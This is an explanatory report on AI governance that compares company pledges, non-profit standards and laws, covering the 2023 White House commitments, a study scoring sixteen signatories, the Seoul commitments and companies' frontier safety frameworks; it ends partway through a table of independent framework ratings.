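# Voluntary and government-led AI governance compared: company pledges, non-profit frameworks, public programmes and laws

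## Who writes the rule, who checks it and what follows a breach

AI governance means the rules and pressures that shape how companies build, test and release artificial intelligence. These include laws, companies' public promises, standards written by non-profit organisations, and voluntary government programmes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, found that most efforts to manage the risks of advanced AI remained voluntary, and that a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of them into legal requirements. According to the review, it is too early to say in detail how the new laws affect companies' practices or the risks themselves, and there is a gap in the evidence on how far companies keep their voluntary commitments.

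### What the rules are about

Most of the schemes concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models (able to do many kinds of task) at or near the highest capability of their time. The models that meet this definition change every few months, so lawmakers tend to use a measurable threshold. California SB 53 (2025), a state law reproduced in the policy archive AGORA, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later rounds of training. A company can work out in advance whether a model will exceed that threshold. However, the amount of computation tracks capability only loosely, and the law requires a state department to review the definition every year.

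Four more terms come up in nearly every case:

- Model weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies them has the model, and can run it without the company's safeguards.
- Red-teaming is a deliberate search for ways to make a model misbehave, by people whose job is to find them before someone hostile does.
- A system card (or model card) is a document that a company publishes about a model, describing how it trained and tested the model and where the model's limits lie.
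- A safety framework is a company's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a danger threshold.

Safety frameworks rest on what Bengio and colleagues, in their review, call if-then commitments. For example, a company might commit to tighten its security, restrict access and monitor use if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. When the review appeared, there was no standardised external audit of these frameworks, in which a body outside the company would check its safety controls.

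### Why "voluntary" and "government-led" overlap

A governance scheme can be both voluntary and government-led, though people often treat the two as opposites. "Voluntary" means a company may decline to take part, and "government-led" means a government designs or runs the scheme.

Environmental policy has decades of examples of voluntary schemes. In *Motivating Without Mandates*, Coglianese and Nash (2016) sort them into public programmes, negotiated agreements and unilateral agreements. A government sets the terms of a public programme before inviting firms to join. Firms and governments draft negotiated agreements together. Firms or trade associations write unilateral agreements without direct input from government. Public programmes dominated in the United States. Wolverton, Griffiths and Brouhle (2004) cite a 1999 count of 42 voluntary environmental initiatives with about 13,000 participants,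 and the federal Environmental Protection Agency ran 33 of the 42.

A law can also leave the content of a rule to the company that must obey it. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish their own safety framework. The law lists the topics the framework must address but does not set the level of risk that is unacceptable. Coglianese (2020), in *Regulatory Abdication in Practice*, uses the term meta-regulation for such deliberate efforts by a government to induce firms to create their own internal rules. Europe has chosen co-regulation, in which a law sets the duty and a code written with industry offers one way to meet it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the EU's AI Act as relying unusually heavily on such instruments compared with earlier European product law, and as leaving companies considerable discretion over how they comply.

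| Arrangement | Who writes the content | May a company decline? | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company | Yes | Safety frameworks, as they began |
| Non-profit standard | A non-profit body, often with companies as members | Yes | Content Credentials |
| Government-brokered pledge | Government and companies, by negotiation | Yes | The 2023 White House commitments |
| Optional government programme | A public body | Yes | The risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency |
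| Law that binds a company to its own rules | The company, under headings that the law sets | No | California's SB 53 |
| Co-regulation | Legislators write the duty; experts and industry shape the code | The duty no, the code yes | The EU AI Act and its code of practice |

Whether a scheme is called voluntary or mandatory is a poor guide to how strict it is. Companies set their own danger thresholds under both purely voluntary frameworks and the Californian law. The main difference is that under the law, a company that departs from its own document risks a civil penalty as well as embarrassment.

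### Five questions for every case

1. Who wrote the rule? A company knows its own technology best, and it can also set a bar that it already clears.
2. Whom does it cover? A rule may reach all developers or only rich ones, and all of a company's models or only the next and most powerful.
3. Who verifies it? The checker may be the company itself, an outsider who reads what the company chose to publish, or a body with the power to look inside.
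4. What does a breach cost? The answer ranges from nothing, through bad press and lost contracts, to fines and removal from the market.
5. How many joined? The number means little until one knows how many companies the scheme was meant to reach.

Whether anyone can hold a company to its word depends largely on who checks its conduct and what follows a breach. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six arrangements for governing AI using a definition of accountability from political theory. Outsiders must be able to see what the company does, a competent body must be able to demand a justification, and that body must be able to impose consequences. Rost rates the US regulator of medical devices as strong on this measure. It reviews AI devices before sale, publishes summaries of its decisions, and can order recalls or withdraw permission to sell. Rost gives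 a lower rating to software that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, partly because its makers can claim trade secrecy. Rost acknowledges that these are one analyst's ratings, but the three-part test is useful without them. A pledge that nobody checks fails the first part, because outsiders cannot see what the company does and so cannot demand a justification for it.

### Four kinds of evidence

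Arguments about whether a scheme "works" often mix up four different findings.

Uptake is the share of relevant companies that sign or adopt a scheme. It is the easiest to measure, and governments usually lead with it when announcing a pledge. But high uptake can mean that the scheme asks for little. Coglianese and Nash report a "participation paradox" in environmental schemes: those with the best rewards tended to attract the fewest members, because governments set demanding entry conditions for them.

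Compliance is the extent to which a scheme's members follow it, and it is hard to measure from outside. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke one pledge into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each signatory on what it had published. A zero can mean that a company did nothing, or that it did the work but released no proof, which may be sensible for security measures.

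Additionality is the change in conduct that the scheme caused, beyond what companies would have done anyway. Of the four, it bears most directly on whether a voluntary scheme was worth having. A good compliance score does not establish additionality, although it seems to.

In an invented example, a pledge lists ten safety practices. Before anyone signs, a company called Alder already follows eight of them and its rival Birch follows three. Only Alder signs. A year later, Alder follows nine and Birch follows four. Both companies added one practice, so on these figures the pledge's estimated effect is (9 − 8) − (4 − 3) = 0. Alder's score of 90 per cent and its five-practice lead over Birch could be mistaken for evidence that the pledge worked, but Alder signed because it was already careful, and its high score mostly reflects which company chose to sign.

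Even that calculation assumes the two companies would have improved at the same pace without the pledge. That assumption is shaky, because Alder had only two practices left to add and Birch had seven. Birch may also have copied something from the pledge without signing it, in which case the estimate of zero is too low. And Alder's ninth point may be for a practice it had followed for years and only now wrote up.

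Researchers who study voluntary programmes have trouble telling whether joining changed what firms did. Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih, in *Evaluating Voluntary Climate Programs in the US*, point out that the decision to join may be correlated with the results. Coglianese and Nash write that governments rarely measure firms' performance before a programme starts, and that comparable figures for non-members are seldom available. A chapter from the US National Academies, *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs*, says such programmes' effectiveness tends to be overstated because of poor data, doubtful credibility and self-selection. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories to AI commitments report what they did for each one, partly so that outsiders can tell whether it changed anything.

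Coglianese and Nash treat a scheme's effect as the number of participants (uptake) multiplied by the average effect on each (additionality), so a scheme with thirty signatories achieves nothing if the average effect is zero. For AI, the number of participants can also mislead, because one frontier developer outside a scheme may matter more than a dozen small firms inside it.

A reduction in harm is the hardest result to show. Safety frameworks deliberately focus on rare disasters. SB 53, for example, defines catastrophic risk by single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. A year without such an incident is almost no evidence that a rule prevented one. Smaller incidents are more frequent, but the recorded number may rise only because companies have started reporting them.

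### When does it pay to keep a promise?

A simple piece of economics helps to explain why checking matters so much. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, analysed lawbreaking in terms of the chance of being caught and the size of the punishment. The same reasoning applies to a company's promise. Let C be the cost of keeping it, p the chance that someone detects a breach, F the legal penalty, and R the loss of reputation and business. A company that counts only money keeps its promise when

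C < p × (F + R).

Suppose a company has promised to let outside experts test every new model before release. In this made-up example, fees and delay cost $20 million per model. No law backs the promise, so the legal penalty, F, is zero. The company would lose $100 million in business if the public learned it had skipped the tests, but with nobody checking, the chance of discovery is 10 per cent. The expected loss from breaking the promise is 0.10 × (0 + 100), or $10 million. That is half of what the tests cost, so the company skips them.

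Keeping the promise saves the company money once the chance of discovery passes 20 per cent. An independent checker who raised that chance to 30 per cent would increase the expected loss from a breach to $30 million, even without a fine. A legislature that left the chance at 10 per cent would need a fine of more than $100 million to make keeping the promise less expensive than breaking it.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same condition to a data-protection law and concludes that the regulator's capacity to detect breaches matters more than the size of the fine. That conclusion depends on the figures in its example, where the fine and the reputational loss together come to 35 times the cost of complying. A detection chance of about 3 per cent is therefore enough to meet the condition, and a larger fine would add little. The formula itself multiplies the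 chance of detection by the total loss, so doubling either has the same effect. The argument is stronger for voluntary commitments, because there is no fine and a company's reputation suffers only if somebody discovers the breach.

The condition leaves out several reasons a company might keep its promise. Some executives keep a promise because they believe in it, and Coglianese and Nash list managers' own values among the reasons firms join voluntary schemes. Staff can refuse, resign or talk to the press, which makes a breach more damaging to the company and more likely to come to light. Fear of future law may matter most. Coglianese and Nash describe a model in which a firm's voluntary effort grows with the threat of regulation, and they conclude from the wider evidence that voluntary programmes work best when there is a threat of mandatory rules. But a new law would apply to the whole industry,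 so each company has some reason to let its rivals do the work of preventing it.

### The general case for and against

The most obvious attraction of a voluntary scheme is speed. Officials can often set one up by administrative action, without waiting for a legislature, and AI models change faster than most legislatures move. Companies also often know better than a regulator where safety improvements are cheapest and most useful. Wang and colleagues note that voluntary measures let companies try different ways of meeting a commitment, and can align practice across countries with different legal systems, which no single legislature can easily do.

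The first objection to voluntary schemes is free riding. A company that stays out, or joins and does little, still benefits if other companies' good conduct reassures the public and holds off legislation. Vague pledges make this easier because nobody can show that a company has broken them. The second objection is the lack of checks. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares ways of governing AI models while they run, rates industry self-regulation the weakest of four scenarios. Three of the methods it considers cannot work under self-regulation because they need a trusted outside body to make a company's assurances meaningful. Self-regulation has an advantage only in keeping a model's written reasoning open to monitoring. The rating covers self-regulation without an independent certifier, so it supports adding one as much as it supports legislation.

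A pledge can also reduce the pressure on politicians to pass anything stronger, by giving the impression that someone has dealt with the problem. Defenders can answer that a pledge may come before a law without replacing it, and the record in AI gives them some support. The 2023 White House commitments were to last until regulation covered the same ground, and California's SB 53 made publishing safety frameworks compulsory after the largest developers had already begun doing it by choice. The legislature wrote in the law that it acted because not every developer was reporting consistently or in enough detail to protect the public.

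## The 2023 White House commitments and how sixteen companies kept them

On 21 July 2023 President Biden convened seven AI companies at the White House to announce eight promises about safety, security and public trust. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (fact sheet in AGORA, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Eight more joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Officials described the pledge as a bridge to government action (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024).

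Only seven companies made the commitments at first, but Tim Fist, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, wrote in its *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that they included most of those with the expertise and computers to build frontier models.

### What the companies promised

The July text, published as the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains these commitments:

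1. Red-team models before major releases, using company staff and independent experts, for risks that include help with weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, self-copying and bias.
2. Share information about dangers, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with other companies and governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and from the company's own insiders.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
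5. Develop watermarks or provenance data (a record of where a file came from) so that people can tell when audio or images come from AI.
6. Publish reports on significant new models, covering their capabilities, limits, proper uses and safety tests.
7. Prioritise research on risks to society, including discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer, and support public education about AI.

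Some of these commitments are much easier to check than others. The companies agreed to restrict access to model weights to staff whose jobs require it and to run a programme for detecting insider threats. On societal risks, they committed "generally" to things like advancing privacy and protecting children, which almost any large company could claim to be doing already. The watermarking promise had no deadline and did not cover text. Caleb Withers, also at CNAS, called leaving out text a missed opportunity because the most powerful systems at the time mostly produced text.

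Nobody had the job of checking whether the companies kept their commitments. Fortune (2023) reported on the day of the announcement that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the companies or hold them to account. Fist wanted a way for companies to prove that they had done enough, because a security measure can be formally in place and still be too weak to prevent theft.

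### Which models counted

The promises that concerned particular models never covered all models. In July, these promises covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. Fist pointed out that a new model that only equalled GPT-4 was out of scope.

The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), applied the promises to models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". The previous threshold was the industry's frontier.

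Suppose one number could measure a model's power. The best model in the industry scores 90, and a smaller company's best scores 60. If the smaller company releases a model that scores 75, the September wording covers it but the July wording does not. Neither version covers a cheap model that scores 55, however many people use it. The change probably mattered most for the September signatories, because several were well behind the frontier and would have promised very little about their own models under the July wording. Neither version makes clear whether "current" means the day a company signs or the day it releases a model. On the second reading, each new model is covered only if it beats the previous best.

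The White House also qualified the commitments in September. Red-teaming now had to be consistent with companies' contracts and with privacy law, and companies had to attend to the listed risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". The White House also added a sentence acknowledging that companies with different roles have different responsibilities. The September commitments therefore covered more of each signatory's models but required somewhat less for each one.

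### How the study awarded points

The most thorough check on the pledge is the study by Wang and colleagues, who judged sixteen companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, making 480 decisions in all. They considered only material the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. For indicators about a model, they looked at the company's flagship.

Two of the researchers scored all 480 pairs separately and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6 per cent. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, which is a little generous, because two people scoring by coin toss would agree about half the time. They attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments, which the companies also had to work from. The whole team settled the other 117 pairs by discussion.

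The indicator on access to model weights shows how the scoring worked. The companies had promised to limit access to people whose job function requires it. To score a point, a company had to have published evidence of a restriction that applied specifically to model weights. OpenAI scored because it had described an internal system that controls access to sensitive resources, including weights. Inflection did not, because it had described limits on access to data and code but not weights. Cohere's restrictions on access to its cloud infrastructure were also not specific enough. Meta had stated an intention but given no evidence of acting on it. All three may have restricted access to their weights adequately without publishing the evidence required.

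### The results

| Company | Signed | Member of the Frontier Model Forum | Points out of 30 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | Yes | 25 | 83% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | Yes | 24 | 80% |
| Google | July 2023 | Yes | 23 | 77% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | Yes | 22 | 73% |
| Amazon | July 2023 | Yes | 20 | 67% |
| Meta | July 2023 | Yes | 20 | 67% |
| IBM | September 2023 | No | 16 | 53% |
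| Nvidia | September 2023 | No | 15 | 50% |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | No | 15 | 50% |
| Palantir | September 2023 | No | 14 | 47% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | No | 13 | 43% |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | No | 12 | 40% |
| Adobe | September 2023 | No | 11 | 37% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | No | 11 | 37% |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | No | 11 | 37% |
| Apple | July 2024 | No | 4 | 13% |

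These add up to 256 points out of 480, an average of 53.3 per cent. But the paper's abstract gives 54 per cent, and the company scores in its text average 52.5 per cent, because they put Palantir three points and Scale AI one point below their indicator-by-indicator totals. The differences don't affect any of the main findings.

The averages for each commitment vary far more.

| Commitment | Average score | Part that most companies documented | Part that fewest documented |
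|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 35% | Testing by outsiders (8 of 16) | Testing for every listed risk (2) |
| Information sharing | 53% | Joining a forum (16) | Sharing with government (2) |
| Weight security | 23% | Security practices for weights (5) | Insider-threat programme (2) |
| Rewards for finding flaws | 34% | Adding AI to an existing scheme (7) | Setting up a new scheme (4) |
| Watermarking | 92% | Marking images (15) | Marking audio (14) |
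| Public reporting | 64% | Capabilities (16) | Severe-risk evaluations (5) |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Safety research (12) | Empowering trust and safety teams (2) |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | Supporting research (9) | Helping citizens understand AI (0) |

The 92 per cent score for watermarking is misleading because eight of the sixteen companies had no flagship model that produced audio or images, and the researchers gave each of them all four points by default. Adobe and Inflection both scored 11 points, but Inflection's total includes the four default points, while Adobe earned its four with working tools. Without those four indicators, Inflection's score falls from 11 out of 30 to 7 out of 26, or 27 per cent. The eight companies that did make such models still averaged about 84 per cent, so watermarking was the best-kept promise even without the default points.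 Many of them used Content Credentials, a labelling standard run by a non-profit.

Palantir raised the average score for weight security because it got all three points by default. As far as the researchers knew, it did not develop frontier models. The paper reports the average both with those points (22.9 per cent) and without them (17 per cent). Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned points by publishing evidence, and none of them documented all three practices.

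This probably reflects a failure to disclose how companies protect their weights more than a failure to protect them. Fist noted that a frontier model costs tens of millions of dollars to train, so companies have a strong commercial reason to guard the weights whatever they promised the White House. Companies may also keep quiet to avoid helping thieves. But Wang and colleagues point out that each practice was documented by at least one company, and conclude that the others could reveal more without harming themselves.

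The weights commitment covered only unreleased weights, a larger gap that no score could capture. Meta was giving away the weights of its Llama models. When Fortune (2023) asked how that fitted with the pledge, a spokesperson said that open release let a wide community find and fix weaknesses, and that Meta had tested Llama 2 for safety. Paul Scharre of CNAS called the treatment of released weights a "gaping hole". He noted that an uncensored version of one Llama 2 model had appeared online within a day of the model's release.

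### When silence counts as a breach

For most of the commitments, a score of zero is weak evidence that a company broke the commitment, because the company never promised to publish what it did. But companies did promise to report publicly on models within scope, so a company that published nothing about such a model did not keep that commitment.

All sixteen companies described what their models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had published safety evaluations that covered severe risks, such as help with biological weapons. IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia had published other safety tests, but these did not earn the point. The shortage of published evaluations of severe risks is the study's clearest evidence that companies fell short, but the researchers treated every flagship model as covered by the pledge, and some may not have been. The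 pledge also let companies withhold results that would be irresponsible to disclose.

In other places the rubric was stricter than the pledge. The companies had promised to set up reward schemes for finding flaws *or* to add AI to their existing ones. Wang and colleagues scored these as two separate indicators, so Google, which extended its existing scheme to attacks on generative AI, scored 50 per cent on a promise it had arguably kept. If either route is enough, eight of the sixteen companies complied, a better result than the 34 per cent average.

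However, a yes-or-no score can credit a scheme that is nearly useless because it leaves out the flaws people most worry about. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a review from the pledge's first anniversary, drew on an assessment of the companies' safety efforts by the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman. It reported that Google's, Microsoft's and Meta's schemes met the pledge's wording but excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. It also reported that OpenAI's scheme excluded problems with its models altogether, whereas Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points, one of them for extending its scheme to model issues. This may be partly because their study's cut-off came about five months later.

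Red-teaming scores have a similar weakness. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI each got the point for outside testing by taking part in one public event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge of 2023, although they had promised to test all major releases within scope.

### Did signing change anything?

The companies that signed first scored higher. Those that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and the September group averaged 44.6 per cent. Apple, which signed only five months before the cut-off, came last.

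The six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum at the end of 2024 also did better, averaging 74.4 per cent against 40.7 per cent for the other ten signatories. The forum is a non-profit industry association for the safe development of frontier AI. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It gives members a restricted setting in which to share information about risks, and it publishes technical reports, partly to help companies meet their voluntary commitments.

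This gap does not prove that the forum works. A small part of it comes from the scoring, because members got two of the 30 points more or less automatically for belonging to a body that shares information. Without those two indicators, the averages are 72.6 and 42.1 per cent.

The bigger difficulty is that the forum's members and the early signatories are almost the same companies. Six of the seven July signatories were members. The exception, Inflection, scored 37 per cent, below the September average. One company is not enough to decide the question, but its score doesn't support the idea that signing early made companies more careful. The six members include some of the world's richest technology companies, with staff to write long safety documents, and several may have been more careful to begin with. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing business practices fitted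 the commitments better.

The researchers gave some points for things companies had done before the pledge. Meta's two points for helping with society's greatest challenges rest on documents from 2022. Salesforce got its point for protecting children through a task force for which the researchers cite a 2019 source. This earlier conduct can count towards compliance, but a pledge made in 2023 can't have caused it.

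Google, however, announced the extension of its reward scheme in 2023 under the title *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI*, which suggests a connection to the pledge. But the study has no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that never signed, such as xAI and Mistral, so nobody can calculate how much of the 53 per cent the pledge caused.

The pledge may have influenced governments more than the companies. Several people told Transformer that it had let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules in action, and the White House said its October 2023 executive order on AI built on the commitments.

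### How to write a better pledge

Wang and colleagues make three recommendations to governments that negotiate such promises.

The first recommendation is that each commitment should state its goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it. "Protect children" does neither. Meta received the point for working with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child sexual exploitation.

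They also want commitments tailored to each company. The sixteen signatories made essentially the same promises, although some barely developed models and had few weights to protect. A separate 2024 White House pledge on sexual abuse images gave Meta and Microsoft different obligations because they run different kinds of platform.

Their last recommendation is public verification, which could be a company report six months after signing. Anthropic already keeps a web page that matches its actions to its promises. Such a page is still the company's own account, but it gives critics specific claims to dispute.

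The third recommendation looks the most valuable because it would make a broken promise easier to detect. However, a pledge with exact duties and a reporting deadline might have attracted fewer than sixteen companies, a drawback of all three recommendations that the paper does not discuss at length.

### What is left of the pledge

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025. As Wang and colleagues note, this did not undo the commitments, which the companies had made separately. The pledge would end once regulations covered "substantially the same issues", but the companies did not specify who would decide this or whether a state law such as California's SB 53 would count.

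The 2023 commitments outlasted the executive order that built on them, and a separate White House Accord followed in September 2026. The 2023 texts are now in an online archive that nobody updates. A company that quietly dropped one of its commitments today would be breaking a promise made to an administration that has left office.

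## The Seoul commitments and the safety frameworks companies published

In May 2024, ten months after the first White House pledge, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Governments had again brokered the pledge, which Britain and South Korea announced. The new requirement was that each company state in writing beforehand what level of danger would make it stop.

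### What the companies signed

Companies had to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The text, archived as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), requires each company to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. The company must explain how it chose the thresholds, give examples of situations that would cross them, and describe how it would respond. The signatories also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

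The pledge also repeats all eight White House commitments in shortened form. Seven of the sixteen companies had never signed the originals, including xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu.

The commitments leave companies a lot of discretion. Companies choose their own thresholds, and governments have a say only "as appropriate". Companies can withhold details that would increase risk or give away sensitive commercial information. They must explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess their models. Nobody is responsible for checking the frameworks, and there is no penalty for failing to publish one. But the commitments do set one useful standard, that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

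### Who published a framework

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published the first such policy that September, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had followed by the time of the Seoul summit.

Four more companies later signed the commitments, bringing the total to twenty. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page records that new names were added on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

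Soon after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of the documents, showed eleven frameworks from the twenty signatories, including one that xAI had marked as a draft. NVIDIA's framework brought the total to twelve by March 2025. METR still counted twelve in December 2025, or 60 per cent of the signatories.

| Signatory | Signed | What it published |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2024 | Framework, before the Seoul summit |
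| OpenAI | May 2024 | Framework, before the Seoul summit |
| Google | May 2024 | Framework, the month of the summit |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver | May 2024 | Frameworks, around the Paris deadline or earlier |
| Magic | By February 2025 | Framework, around the Paris deadline or earlier |
| xAI | May 2024 | Draft around the deadline, final version in August 2025 |
| NVIDIA | By February 2025 | Framework, by March 2025 |
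| IBM | May 2024 | Summary of its existing governance practices |
| Samsung | May 2024 | Framework for AI that runs on its devices |
| Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | May 2024 | None |
| 01.AI, MiniMax | By February 2025 | None |

Counts of the companies that failed to publish a safety framework differ because of IBM and Samsung. METR lists six signatories that published nothing and mentions IBM and Samsung separately, while *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight failures. Eight seems fairer, because METR notes that IBM's summary is not a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's document concerns on-device AI.

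Companies have since revised their frameworks, but there is no sign of the missing ones. The latest version of the list, METR's *Published company policies*, includes version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy. The non-profit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which reviewed nine companies in July, found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework.

Publishing a document also fulfilled only part of the promise. Nine days after the Paris summit opened, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the original sixteen companies had not met every component. It cited Meta and xAI, among others, though both had published documents.

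Still, there is better evidence that the Seoul pledge changed what companies did than there is for the White House one. METR's August 2024 analysis covered three companies' policies, and METR (2025) compared twelve by March 2025. Meta published its framework on 3 February 2025 and Microsoft on 8 February, according to a copy of METR's list in Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*. Some of these companies might have written a framework eventually, but Meta and Microsoft publishing within days of the deadline suggests that it mattered. This is evidence that the pledge led companies to publish frameworks, not that it made their models safer. It also comes from a period when frameworks were voluntary, whereas California and the EU now require them from the largest developers.

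### From a test result to a decision

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its second version of April 2025, shows how such a document is supposed to work. For biological and chemical weapons, it has five steps:

1. Define the harm. Severe harm means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic losses run to hundreds of billions of dollars.
2. Set the thresholds. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole production process without a person.
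3. Test the model. Staff try to draw out its full abilities and write up the results in a report.
4. Add safeguards. A High model needs them before release, along with suitable security during development. A Critical model needs them even while OpenAI is still developing it.
5. Decide. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which has the final say.

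The last step gives executives considerable freedom. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out that OpenAI's leadership may accept remaining risks and may decide without the advisory group. The board can reverse the decision.

The second and third steps leave even more to judgement. In a hypothetical test, forty people with basic scientific training plan a set of harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the steps in making a weapon. Twenty use only tools available in 2021 and get 20 per cent of the tasks right. The other twenty also use the new model and get 35 per cent right, so the model adds 15 percentage points. OpenAI's framework doesn't specify how large an increase counts as "meaningful", and the Future of Life Institute found no clear mapping from the framework's thresholds to particular tests. If staff decide that 15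 points is meaningful, the model needs strong safeguards before release; otherwise, OpenAI can release it without them. An outsider with the full results could not show that either decision broke the framework.

OpenAI set a more measurable threshold for AI that improves AI. Under one version of the Critical level, a model produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. People could still disagree about what counts as a generation.

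### What the frameworks share and where they differ

METR compared the twelve frameworks as they stood in December 2025 and looked for nine common elements.

| Element | Frameworks that have it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards for released models | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
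| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that draw out full capabilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Timing of tests | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Accountability measures | 12 | None |
| A process for updates | 12 | None |

The elements that all twelve share are the easiest to promise. The central Seoul promise requires a threshold, a condition for not deploying and a condition for not developing. Only six of the twenty signatories had all three: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. This count is a little strict because the Seoul text allows thresholds that measure something other than capability. But it is also lenient because METR recorded whether a condition existed, not how firm it was.

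By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their promises to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute. Microsoft and G42 were not among the nine companies the institute reviewed.

The companies also define catastrophe differently. xAI's threshold for malicious use is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 500 people and injured nobody else would meet xAI's definition but not OpenAI's. Google DeepMind uses the term "severe harm" without giving a figure. Cohere's framework mostly covers everyday harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs, although the Seoul signatories had promised frameworks about severe risks. Cohere argued that research on dangers like self-replicating AI was too immature to rely on.

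Some thresholds depend on what other companies do. Meta's 2025 framework requires it to stop development only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk. If a rival had already released a model that could guide a catastrophic attack, an equally capable Meta model would not uniquely enable that attack and would fall below the threshold, even though either model would make the attack easier.

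One reasonable argument for comparing risks this way is that a company that withholds a widely available capability protects few people and loses customers. Stelling and colleagues cite the Frontier Model Forum's concern that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. But if every company measures itself against the others, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. The Seoul text contains no exception for what rivals do, though it does not forbid a company from writing one into its own threshold.

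### How independent reviewers rate the texts

The most detailed assessment of the frameworks comes from Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. They scored all twelve against 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100 per cent, giving less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". The criteria fall into four groups that count equally towards the overall score: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them and decides what is acceptable, how it reduces them ("treatment"), and who is in charge ("governance").

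| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
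| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
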